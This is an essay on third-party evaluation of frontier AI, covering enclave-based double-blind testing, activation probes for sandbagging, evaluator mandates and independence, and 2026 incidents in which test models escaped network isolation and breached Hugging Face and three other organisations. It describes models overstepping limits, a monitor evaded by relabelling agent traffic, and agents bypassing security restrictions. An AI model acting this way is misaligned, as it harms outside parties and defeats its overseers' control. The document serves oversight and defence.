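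1. One party rents the enclave and starts it. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
2. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built in. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the prompts and the test code.
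4. Each party reviews and approves the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, provided that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they agreed should have it.

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tried an early version of double-blind evaluation with AISI and Anthropic, using the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of test data. The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026, and Google announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Isaac, Messing and Lum. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. Staff at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second set of prompts about harmful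 content in its own country.

The protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding against the user. In this test, the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. Google's services signed and verified the proof of what was running, and part of Google's code could not be inspected and was not limited to approved functions, because rewriting it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The pilot shows that a developer and an evaluator can run such a test, but the evaluator still had to trust Google to some extent to keep its prompts secret. The test offered better secrecy than ordinary black-box access, but the testers still saw only the model's answers.

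Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that the hardware disables debugging tools inside enclaves, so testers can't step through their code to see why it crashed. Developers can help by supplying a mock model for testers to debug their code on beforehand.

Testers may examine a different version of the system from the one customers get, and an enclave could also help with this. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a working prototype that publishes signed test results in a public register, so users can check whether they are using the system the auditors tested.

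### An architecture for reading a model's internals

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes an enclave where testers could see more than a model's answers. Confidential computing would protect the model's weights and the test. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" would give testers measurements from inside the model without the raw parameters. A controlled exit, which the paper calls a governed egress pipeline, would limit how much anyone could extract.

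A test for sandbagging on such a system might go as follows:

1. The developer loads the model into the enclave, and the tester checks the signed proof of what is running.
2. The tester asks the interface to record activations while the model answers a set of questions, some honestly and some while deliberately underperforming.
3. The tester's code trains a probe on those activations inside the enclave and applies it to new answers.
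4. The exit checks the request against agreed limits and releases the probe's scores. The activations stay inside.

Measurements that leave the system can reveal a model's weights. The model's computation includes multiplying a list of *d* numbers, *x*, by a matrix of weights, *W*. A tester who could choose *x* freely and read *Wx* exactly would need only *d* independent choices of *x* to calculate all of *W*. Hurel and colleagues cite researchers who stole part of a commercial language model. An interface can prevent this by limiting how many measurements testers take, how precise they are, or which inputs testers can set. Each limit also makes the testers' instruments less sensitive, and nobody has yet shown how tight the limits can be before the tests stop working.

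The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, which differ in whom each side has to trust. According to the paper, the underlying confidential computing is ready for production use, but the interface for testers is only a design and still needs to be built and validated. The paper recommends starting with a small pilot facility.

The closest thing to a working version is a trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, and Tinfoil, which sells enclave services. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave and captured its activations with AISI's open-source software. The enclave added 33 to 38% to the running time, compared with 5 to 7% in ordinary use. Because GLM-5.1's weights are public, the trial showed that the method runs but did not test whether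 it would keep weights secret.

The percentages understate the slowdown. To record activations, the software has to switch off a shortcut that lets the graphics chip replay a sequence of operations from one instruction. In timings for another model, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with recording on. With recording inside an enclave, it took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as normal, so a tester with a fixed amount of machine time would get about a fifth as many tokens. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could recover some of the lost speed by switching off the shortcut only for the layers under study.

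*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that enclaves were not designed to withstand sustained attack by the most capable adversaries, such as states. It proposes a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and run the model entirely inside, with only a minimal interface to the outside.

### When the model under test attacks somebody else

In work published in May 2026, Hurel and colleagues focused on harm people might cause with access, through malice or mistake, and mostly left out harm that a model causes by itself. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, that summer's best-known breach, first appeared in OpenAI's research environment the same month.

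In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to a highly capable research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that the company used only internally.

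The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI brought in METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and published a technical report on 26 August.

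The technical report showed that OpenAI had earlier chances to prevent the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI concluded that its alignment work had failed as much as its security. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has since taken measures to stop agents from organising complex attacks by themselves.

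OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records, and it published the result on 30 July. According to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of the 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet were affected. In three incidents, the summary says, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations.

Irregular, the security company that had worked with AISI on hacking tests, supplied the test environment. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was looking for hidden information in a hacking exercise when it came across real systems on the internet and mistook them for part of the exercise. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

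Anthropic had run the models with their safety training intact but without the classifiers and monitoring that guard its public products. It began the review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, identified the three incidents on Friday, and notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training, tighter security and organisational changes.

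OpenAI's models got through the barriers in its tests, while Anthropic's tests ran in a misconfigured environment that was open to the internet. Checking the configuration would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI also needed to notice the escape and stop it.

### Rules for containing a test

These cases suggest that before each test run of a model that can act on other systems, someone should verify the isolation by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. They should repeat the check whenever the configuration changes. A contract that makes isolation the contractor's job doesn't replace this check. Anthropic said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and a contractor would do well to take the same view. The test machines should also share nothing with the developer's other systems. Anthropic ran its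 evaluations on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems, which protected Anthropic but not the three outside organisations.

Strict isolation makes some tests less realistic, because an agent that normally browses the web can use only saved pages or a short list of approved sites. That loss of realism is acceptable for tests of hacking ability, but a filtered, closely monitored connection may be enough for other tasks.

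Someone also has to supervise the test while it runs. Testers can leave network monitoring on when they switch off a model's refusals. Checking a sample of transcripts afterwards would be a weak substitute. Only six of the 141,006 runs were affected, so a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had a 4% chance of including one. Software therefore has to screen every run, and people have to read what it flags.

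The supervisor needs authority to stop the test without asking a manager. Any unexpected outside connection should also stop it automatically, because agents can do a lot of damage while a person reads an alert. Stopping one run may not be enough if others use the same environment. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, before it knew how many incidents there had been. Testers will lose work to false alarms, so their schedule should allow for it.

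The last rule is to tell affected parties quickly, even before the investigation is complete. Hugging Face spent at least five days responding to an attack without knowing its source, and with an early call it would have known whom to ask for records. Anthropic sent notices three days after it had identified the incidents, and had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its account. Hurel and colleagues recommend contract clauses that require developers and evaluators to notify each other of incidents. The same contracts could set a deadline in hours for telling outsiders and name the person who has to do it. For that to work, the test logs must record which outside systems each run contacted.

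### Should security limit access?

A developer can argue that these dangers justify keeping outsiders away from its most sensitive systems. It can never recall stolen weights, and each additional organisation with access gives attackers another way in. A small non-profit can't defend itself against a foreign intelligence service, and enclaves may not stop one either.

Supporters of deeper access reply that other industries have learned to let outsiders work with secrets, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do every day. Trask and colleagues point to medicine, where a platform called MedPerf tests AI models on patient data that never leaves the hospital. These industries have worked out how to vet people, restrict copying and punish leaks, but none of them has had to protect anything quite like model weights from the people inspecting them. Leaked weights can give a stranger a working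 copy of the model, which makes them different from a leaked bank file. Bank examiners also work under laws that punish disclosure, while AI evaluators mostly have only a contract.

Most deep testing, however, can be done through an interface without handing over the weights. Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and laptops also reduces the risk from weak security at their own organisations. The extra risk is small if many employees already have the same access. In a hypothetical company where 2,000 staff could see a system, adding six evaluators would increase the number of people with access by 0.3%. Employees leak secrets too. Hurel and colleagues cite, among other cases, a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres.

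Keeping outsiders away would not have prevented the 2026 breaches either. OpenAI's happened in an internal test, and the Anthropic cases involved a contractor's environment that the developer had not checked. Apollo Research (2026) warns that governments and outside evaluators may soon be unable to verify safety claims about loss of control if they are refused access. RUSI recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

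Security can justify controlling where evaluators work, which machines they use and what they take away, but it rarely justifies stopping them from examining something that the developer's own risk staff can examine. A developer can more easily defend refusing to let an evaluator keep a copy of the weights, or postponing a hacking test with reduced safeguards until someone has verified that the model can't reach the internet.

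## Mandate, independence and the duty to respond

Evaluators can have desks, laptops and access to every training record and still change nothing if the developer can ignore their findings. Companies that hire people to attack their networks agree on rules of engagement with them in advance. An AI red team needs a similar written mandate, which should also specify how the developer must respond to the findings.

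### What the mandate should settle

Charnock and colleagues discuss most of the necessary terms in their proposal for embedded assessments. A full mandate would have about seven clauses:

1. Questions: either side can suggest questions, but the testers choose the final list and decide how to measure the answers. A developer that chose alone could pick tests it expected to pass.
2. Starting a test: certain events, such as a serious incident or a major change to the monitors, entitle testers to begin without an invitation. Otherwise the developer may invite them only when it expects a good result.
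3. Unexpected findings: testers may follow a lead outside the original plan. If they need more access, a named person has to grant it or explain the refusal within a few days.
4. Reporting: findings go to a senior person who does not manage the team under test.
5. Response: the developer fixes each problem or refuses in writing by a set date, and names who is responsible.
6. Stopping: the mandate says who can halt a test, pause a training run or delay a release, and who can overrule them.
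7. Protection and ending: the developer promises not to sue testers for work within the rules or punish staff for helping them. It cannot end the agreement early without giving a public reason.

If testers have the right to follow unexpected findings, the developer can no longer predict how much sensitive material they will see. But testers who have to keep to the original plan will mostly find problems that somebody already suspected.

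Deadlines should depend on how serious the finding is. The figures in this table are invented.

| Finding | First reply | Fix, or refusal with reasons | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: a monitor often flags harmless activity | 5 working days | 60 days | Testers list it as unresolved in their next report |
| Serious: an agent can avoid a monitor | 1 working day | 7 days | The board's safety committee takes over |
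| Critical: an agent is attacking outside systems | 1 hour | Stop at once, and give written reasons before restarting | The board hears the same day, and so does any government body named in the mandate |

METR found a flaw at Anthropic in March 2026 that would count as serious. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and removed it from monitoring altogether. METR also found a bug that left subagents (helpers that an agent starts) unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. A short deadline is therefore enough for some serious faults. A fault in how a model was trained could take months to correct, and the developer would have to take another step in the meantime, such as removing the agent's permissions.

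Testers also need to check how the developer responded to their findings. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published its original review, an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, and a list of the differences between the two. It also promised another update if changes in the final report affected its opinions. Testers could check a repaired monitor or filter in the same way, by repeating their attack.

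The clause that lets testers stop work is the hardest to agree on. Testers should be able to halt their own tests immediately, but none of the terms announced in 2026 appears to let an outside evaluator pause a training run or delay a release. One possible compromise is for a critical finding to delay the release temporarily, say by five working days. An executive from outside the product team would then have to fix the problem or give the board written reasons for going ahead. A developer can usually pause a training run and resume it from a checkpoint, so a short hold there would mainly waste computing time.

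### When the developer disagrees

If testers report the labelling flaw and the developer replies that no agent would ever change that setting, what happens next depends on the escalation route in the mandate. Charnock and colleagues compare four such routes.

| Route | What happens to the disagreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | The developer's refusal stands, and testers can only publish what their contract allows | Senior managers may never hear about it |
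| Senior safety officer | The officer reviews the finding and is accountable for the response | The officer may want to play it down, or lack the authority to impose a costly fix |
| Board or trust | People outside management can order a fix, if they have that power | They may depend on management for information, and someone has to define which findings reach them |
| Government | Officials can investigate and, where the law allows, order a fix | Developers may refuse to host testers who can report them |

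METR's public report on its work at Anthropic describes no formal process for handling a finding that the company refused to act on. Anthropic made repairs quickly, which shows that a cooperative developer can manage without one, but it is unclear what would have happened if a repair had meant pausing a profitable product.

A senior safety officer is easy to add, since Anthropic already has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but companies reorganise. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of press reports, records that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had been responsible for monitoring catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. Those groups may do the work well, but a mandate that named only the old team would now refer to a team that no longer exists. The mandate should name an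 office, a deputy, and someone who takes over if the company abolishes both.

Charnock and colleagues suggest OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as board-level routes. They would involve government only in exceptional cases, such as a possible crime or an imminent danger, and have the evaluator send officials a largely unredacted account. They recommend using the routes in order, so that the developer can first try to fix the problem internally. That is sensible for the labelling flaw, but it would take too long for an attack in progress on another company's systems, when the testers should be able to contact every level at once.

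All of these routes depend on the testers knowing that the developer has not acted. Evaluators who leave after three weeks may not find out until their next visit, if there is one.

### A model OpenAI held back and a warning it did not act on

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. ITPro reports that the company decided not to, because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks. The finding came from OpenAI's own tests, after the Hugging Face breach and a summer of bad publicity, so the decision is weak evidence of how the company would respond to an outsider's finding in a quieter year. OpenAI says that outside assessments have also shaped its deployment decisions, but this is its own account.

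An earlier warning had less effect. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. According to the letter, two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from the New York Times, so it is second-hand at best. They also complained that OpenAI left the warnings out of its reply to an inquiry in August.

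OpenAI has since run its new monitors on a replay of the breach, and says they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Better monitoring might therefore have prevented the breach, although an attack is easier to catch when you already know what it looked like.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra affected one product with a fault that OpenAI could measure, whereas better monitoring of tests would have slowed down every new model to reduce a risk that had not yet caused visible harm. Under a mandate with deadlines, the executives could still have disagreed with their staff, but one of them would have had to sign a written refusal, and the board would have seen it before the breach.

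### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that Accenture would evaluate it from the inside. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic chose Accenture and pays for its work. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies also have a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025.

The same day, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter on what makes an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent".

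 AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives the letter's minimum conditions:

- No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator.
- The evaluator has no other significant business with such a company.
- No payment or other reward depends on what the evaluator finds.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it fails the other two. Other business matters because a harsh report could put it at risk. A hypothetical firm that earns $5 million a year from evaluating a developer and $100 million from selling that developer's products could lose far more than the evaluation fee, and its managers would notice this without being offered a bribe. Anthropic can answer that few organisations have Accenture's staff and experience of how businesses use AI, and that non-profits can't expand fast enough. Both points may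 be true, and they justify using Accenture to find faults, but they are a weaker reason to rely on its reports as independent evidence.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. With a pool, developers would pay into a common fund and someone else would assign the evaluators, so no evaluator would lose income by offending one company. Brundage and colleagues also want a government-backed non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and standard terms so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

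Shares can create the same pressure as fees. The letter's conditions, as AFP reports them, cover companies that own evaluators but not evaluators who own shares in companies. American rules for financial auditors cover both money and employment. Audit firms must describe any relationship that might affect their independence before accepting a client and every year afterwards. AI evaluators could adopt the same practice now. Banning everyone with past ties to a developer would go too far, because so few people have the skills.

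Evaluators who take no money still depend on developers. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, though critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. But it needs each developer's permission to test the next model, and a developer that dislikes a report can decline to renew the agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. A multi-year agreement that the developer can end only for stated reasons would reduce the pressure on evaluators to please developers.

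Under long agreements, evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for years may start to adopt the staff's views. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having colleagues who do not work on site review the findings. Each new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems, so off-site review is probably the better choice while evaluators are scarce.

### Legal protection for testers

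Red-teamers do things that a developer's terms of use usually forbid, such as trying to get weapons advice from a model, so the developer could close their accounts or sue them. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors proposed two safe harbours for people who test AI systems in good faith. The legal one is a company's promise not to sue these testers, and the technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the research. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a post by some of the proposal's co-authors alongside an open letter, which focused on independent tests of closed models with millions of users.

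The idea of a safe harbour for researchers came from computer security, where the American cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised. AI companies seem to have adopted it only in part. Bounties and public challenges, such as Anthropic's, permit people to attack particular safeguards under particular rules, but they do little for a researcher who finds a fault in an ordinary product without an invitation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still urging developers and policymakers to introduce safe harbours, and Charnock and colleagues treat a safe harbour as something an evaluation agreement could include.

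A safe harbour needs limits so that thieves can't claim its protection by posing as researchers. Charnock and colleagues would protect only work that keeps to the agreed methods and scope. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid a liability gap, in which nobody has to pay for harm that a test causes. The breaches of 2026 make this a practical concern. A developer's promise can't bind anyone else, so a company whose systems a test damaged could still sue.

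The agreement should also set out what happens if a court demands the testers' notes. It should preserve any right testers have to report wrongdoing to the authorities, because a confidentiality clause might otherwise deter them from making a report that the law allows.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a great deal from a developer's staff, who need protection too. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in a dispute partly about how they had talked to outsiders.

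The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking information about the design of its models to an outside researcher. On 1 September, The Information had published a story claiming that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security team later asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, a messaging app. The company fired all three a week later. Greenblatt, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, denies leaking anything to The Information.

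OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full, the company refers to "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described, and says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not explain the breach more specifically.

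The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, give their side:

- Korbak says he followed OpenAI's policies on working with outside investigators while the company was still writing them. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR.
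- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable. He says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the company to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

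All three had been raising safety concerns, and Balesni believes this is why they lost their jobs. OpenAI has published no evidence for its account, and the researchers have an obvious interest in theirs, so outsiders can't tell which is right. Disappearing messages may have removed evidence that could have cleared the researchers or supported the company.

The dismissals can discourage other staff, whichever side is right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with these organisations. A mandate is a good place to do this, and could list the approved channels, what staff may share through them, and who can authorise an exception. Before dismissing anyone over contact with an evaluator, the company could give written reasons to the employee and a board member.

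House Democrats want Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Such a promise would need limits, since a company has to be able to act against someone who gives its designs to a competitor. It could cover anything staff tell a named evaluator through an approved channel and any legally protected report to the authorities.

### What laws and agreements require

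Most of the terms above are still voluntary, but some outside testing is now a legal duty.

| Source | Duty | Force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing | Binding since 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Signatories ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" | Companies choose whether to sign |
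| Illinois SB 315 (2026), section 10 | Large frontier developers publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section | State law |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 29 September 2026 | Six companies commit to independent external auditors | Voluntary |

The EU's appendix exempts a signatory from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the signatory searched early and could not find anyone qualified. Small evaluators are scarce, so the second exemption could matter a good deal.

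The Commission's powers come closest to a right to stop a release. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But an outside red team can't use these powers itself and can only try to persuade officials to use them.

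California has considered other approaches. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit comes after the harm, but the prospect of one gives developers a reason to keep good records of how they responded to findings.

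Illinois requires a compliance audit, which differs from red-teaming. Suppose a company's published policy is to test its agent monitors every three months. An auditor would check the records to confirm that the tests took place. A red team would try changing the label on an agent's traffic, and might find that the monitors then miss that traffic. The company could pass the audit despite this flaw, or fail it over missing paperwork even if its monitors worked well. An audit is also only as demanding as the policy it checks, and many developers' safety frameworks lack measurable thresholds.

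Brundage and colleagues would have auditors both check a company's claims and evaluate its systems against wider standards. A law could partly achieve this by requiring auditors to confirm that a red team had tested the main safeguards and that the company had responded to every serious finding.

### Who should make the final decision?

Developers have good reasons for wanting to keep the final decision. They know their systems best, and testers make mistakes. In the sandbagging game, the blue team accused all three honest models. An evaluator with a veto might also use it too readily, because an unnecessary delay would do the evaluator little harm. If two organisations share the decision, each can blame the other when something goes wrong. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models even with embedded evaluators. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed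 embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

The best argument against leaving the decision to developers is that other people bear much of the harm. Let *p* be the probability that releasing now would cause a harm that a delay would prevent, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the cost of the delay. Delay is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *C*, or

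*p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose that delaying a release costs the developer $20 million and would prevent a harm of $2 billion. The delay is then worthwhile if the risk of harm is above 1%. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, its own threshold is 10%, so it would go ahead at a 5% risk even though society would be better off waiting. Customers also lose from the delay. If they lose $40 million, society's threshold rises to 3%, which is still well below the developer's. Competition adds to the problem, because a company that waits may lose business to one that doesn't.

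A temporary hold that only the board can lift seems a reasonable balance for a hosted model. The developer keeps the final decision, but its executives can't make it in a hurry or without leaving a record. The case for an outside veto is stronger when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, because *H* then includes harm over many years that no later repair can prevent. Such a veto should belong to a public authority, which has to answer for its decisions in court, and the red team should supply the evidence.

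## Keeping a programme running for years

A hosted model can stay in use for years while its developer keeps changing it and people keep finding new uses for it. Testers have to know when to test it again and what earlier teams found, even if everyone who worked on the release test has left.

### When to test again

Another test is worth running when something has happened that could make the last result wrong. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators agree in advance on a list of such events. Their list includes a large rise in capability, more inference compute, new tools, changes to monitoring or agents' permissions, a serious incident, and evidence that a safeguard has failed. The table contains a longer list, with a proposed response to each event.

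| Trigger | Who knows first | What testers do |
|---|---|---|
| A set time has passed | Everyone | Repeat the full test |
| New checkpoint, filter or scaffold | The developer | Rerun every attack that ever worked, then test what changed |
| New tool or permission | The developer | Attack the model through the new tool |
| Somebody publishes an enhancement | Everyone | Try it on the current model and on the version first released |
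| Incident or near miss | The developer or the victim | Reproduce it, then look for variants |
| Jump on a cheap tracking test | The testers | Find the cause, then test that area in depth |

Only the developer knows in advance about a new checkpoint or permission, so the agreement should require it to tell the testers before it makes the change. Without notice, the testers may learn of the change only when something goes wrong. The agreement should also define precisely which changes require notice, because the two sides can disagree about whether a change is big enough.

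Testers can check for unannounced changes by running a small set of tasks, called a tracking test, on the public product every week. They need a rule for telling a real jump from luck. Suppose a model solves each of 100 tasks 40% of the time. Its weekly score will reach 50 by chance about once or twice a year. If testers rerun the tasks whenever this happens, and investigate only when the second score also reaches 50, they will have a false alarm about once in 25 years. The tracking test is cheap to run, but a model could learn one dangerous trick without changing the total much.

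### Choosing a schedule

A fixed-length assessment is the easiest to arrange, because both sides can plan for a known number of people and weeks. But Charnock and colleagues warn that a hard deadline discourages evaluators from following up surprises, and the findings soon go out of date. CNA reports that METR and Redwood Research's assessment of OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026 covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, the first day of the assessment, while OpenAI was already expanding it. Their public summary came out on 22 October, so it described the system as it had been three months earlier.

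Periodic assessments, say every three months, let evaluators check whether fixes have held and compare results over time. But staff know when the evaluators are coming and can tidy up the records first. Event-based assessments focus effort on times when the risk has just changed, although some of the events that trigger them, such as a serious incident, occur only once harm has been done.

Unannounced assessments let evaluators see how people work on an ordinary day. International nuclear inspectors, the US Food and Drug Administration and British food hygiene officers all use them. For a surprise visit, an AI developer might have to find laptops and supervisors at short notice, or even pause a training run. It can avoid much of this disruption by vetting the evaluators and issuing their equipment in advance.

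Random timing can leave faults undiscovered for longer, though. If testers visit every six months on known dates, a fault that appears at a random moment will wait three months on average for the next visit. If the visits are completely random but still average one every six months, the average wait doubles to six months, because some gaps are long and a fault is more likely to fall in a long one. Picking one random day in each half-year is a good compromise. The average wait is then three and a half months, and staff can't prepare for a known date, although they can relax once that half-year's visit is over.

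Evaluators who are there all the time can investigate a change on the day it happens and follow a fix until it works. Charnock and colleagues think AI is already moving fast enough to justify this, and they want these evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Where a permanent team isn't yet feasible, they would use periodic reviews, with extra ones after important events. A permanent team is easiest to justify for monitoring and agents' permissions, which developers change often. A company's governance changes more slowly, so Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review only once or twice a year.

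### The intervals in published policies

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in September 2023 and called for tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

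Rushed elicitation is a problem, but doubling the interval between tests was a large response to a three-day delay. Anthropic could have kept a quick test every three months and added a thorough one every six.

| Policy | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (September 2023) | Tests every three months |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 (October 2024) | A full assessment after six months, or after effective compute has risen more than fourfold |
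| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Microsoft (as of December 2025) | Tests at least every six months |
| Naver (as of December 2025) | Tests every three months, or when performance has risen sixfold |
| EU Code of Practice | An updated report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months on a company's most capable models, with exceptions |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. Even this fairly clear rule led to an argument. The post *anthropic rewrote its rsp* complains that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether an assessment was due. Someone apparently from Anthropic replied that the policy required an assessment at least every six months.

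A deadline for a report is weaker than a deadline for a test, unless the report must include new results. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all of its public models and the internal models it thinks could add significant risk. This is broader than a test of the newest model, so older models still on sale get some attention.

The EU's Code also calls for an earlier update when a model changes materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute. A model can be exempt from the six-monthly update if its capabilities and uses have not changed. A developer might apply this exemption to any model whose weights are unchanged, but outsiders can make such a model much more capable. To rely on the exemption safely, the developer would first have to test the old model with new methods.

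Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The threat of a fine may make companies keep their commitments, but it also gives them a reason to word those commitments vaguely.

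A testing agreement meant to last three years should set out its own intervals, because the developer can rewrite its policy before the agreement ends. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year. Frequent revision is reasonable in a new field, and Anthropic publishes a record of its changes.

### What each team leaves for the next

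Testers need a register of findings detailed enough for a newcomer to repeat each attack. Each entry should give the prompts and tools used, the version tested, the access testers had, the severity, the fix, and the date of the last retest. The register should also include near misses, because safety engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power treat these as early warnings.

A register becomes unreliable when people close entries because the developer says it has fixed the fault. In their work at OpenAI, METR and Redwood also found a possible way for Codex agents to get round security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. The evaluators have not verified OpenAI's subsequent repairs. Such entries should stay open, marked "fixed according to the developer", until somebody has repeated the attack and tried simple variants.

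A fix that passes its retest can still fail later. If each software update had a hypothetical 2% chance of undoing the fix, its chance of surviving 50 updates would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. Testers should turn each successful attack into an automatic test and run it after every update. They also have to maintain these tests, because if an attack fails only because a menu has moved, the safeguard will appear to work.

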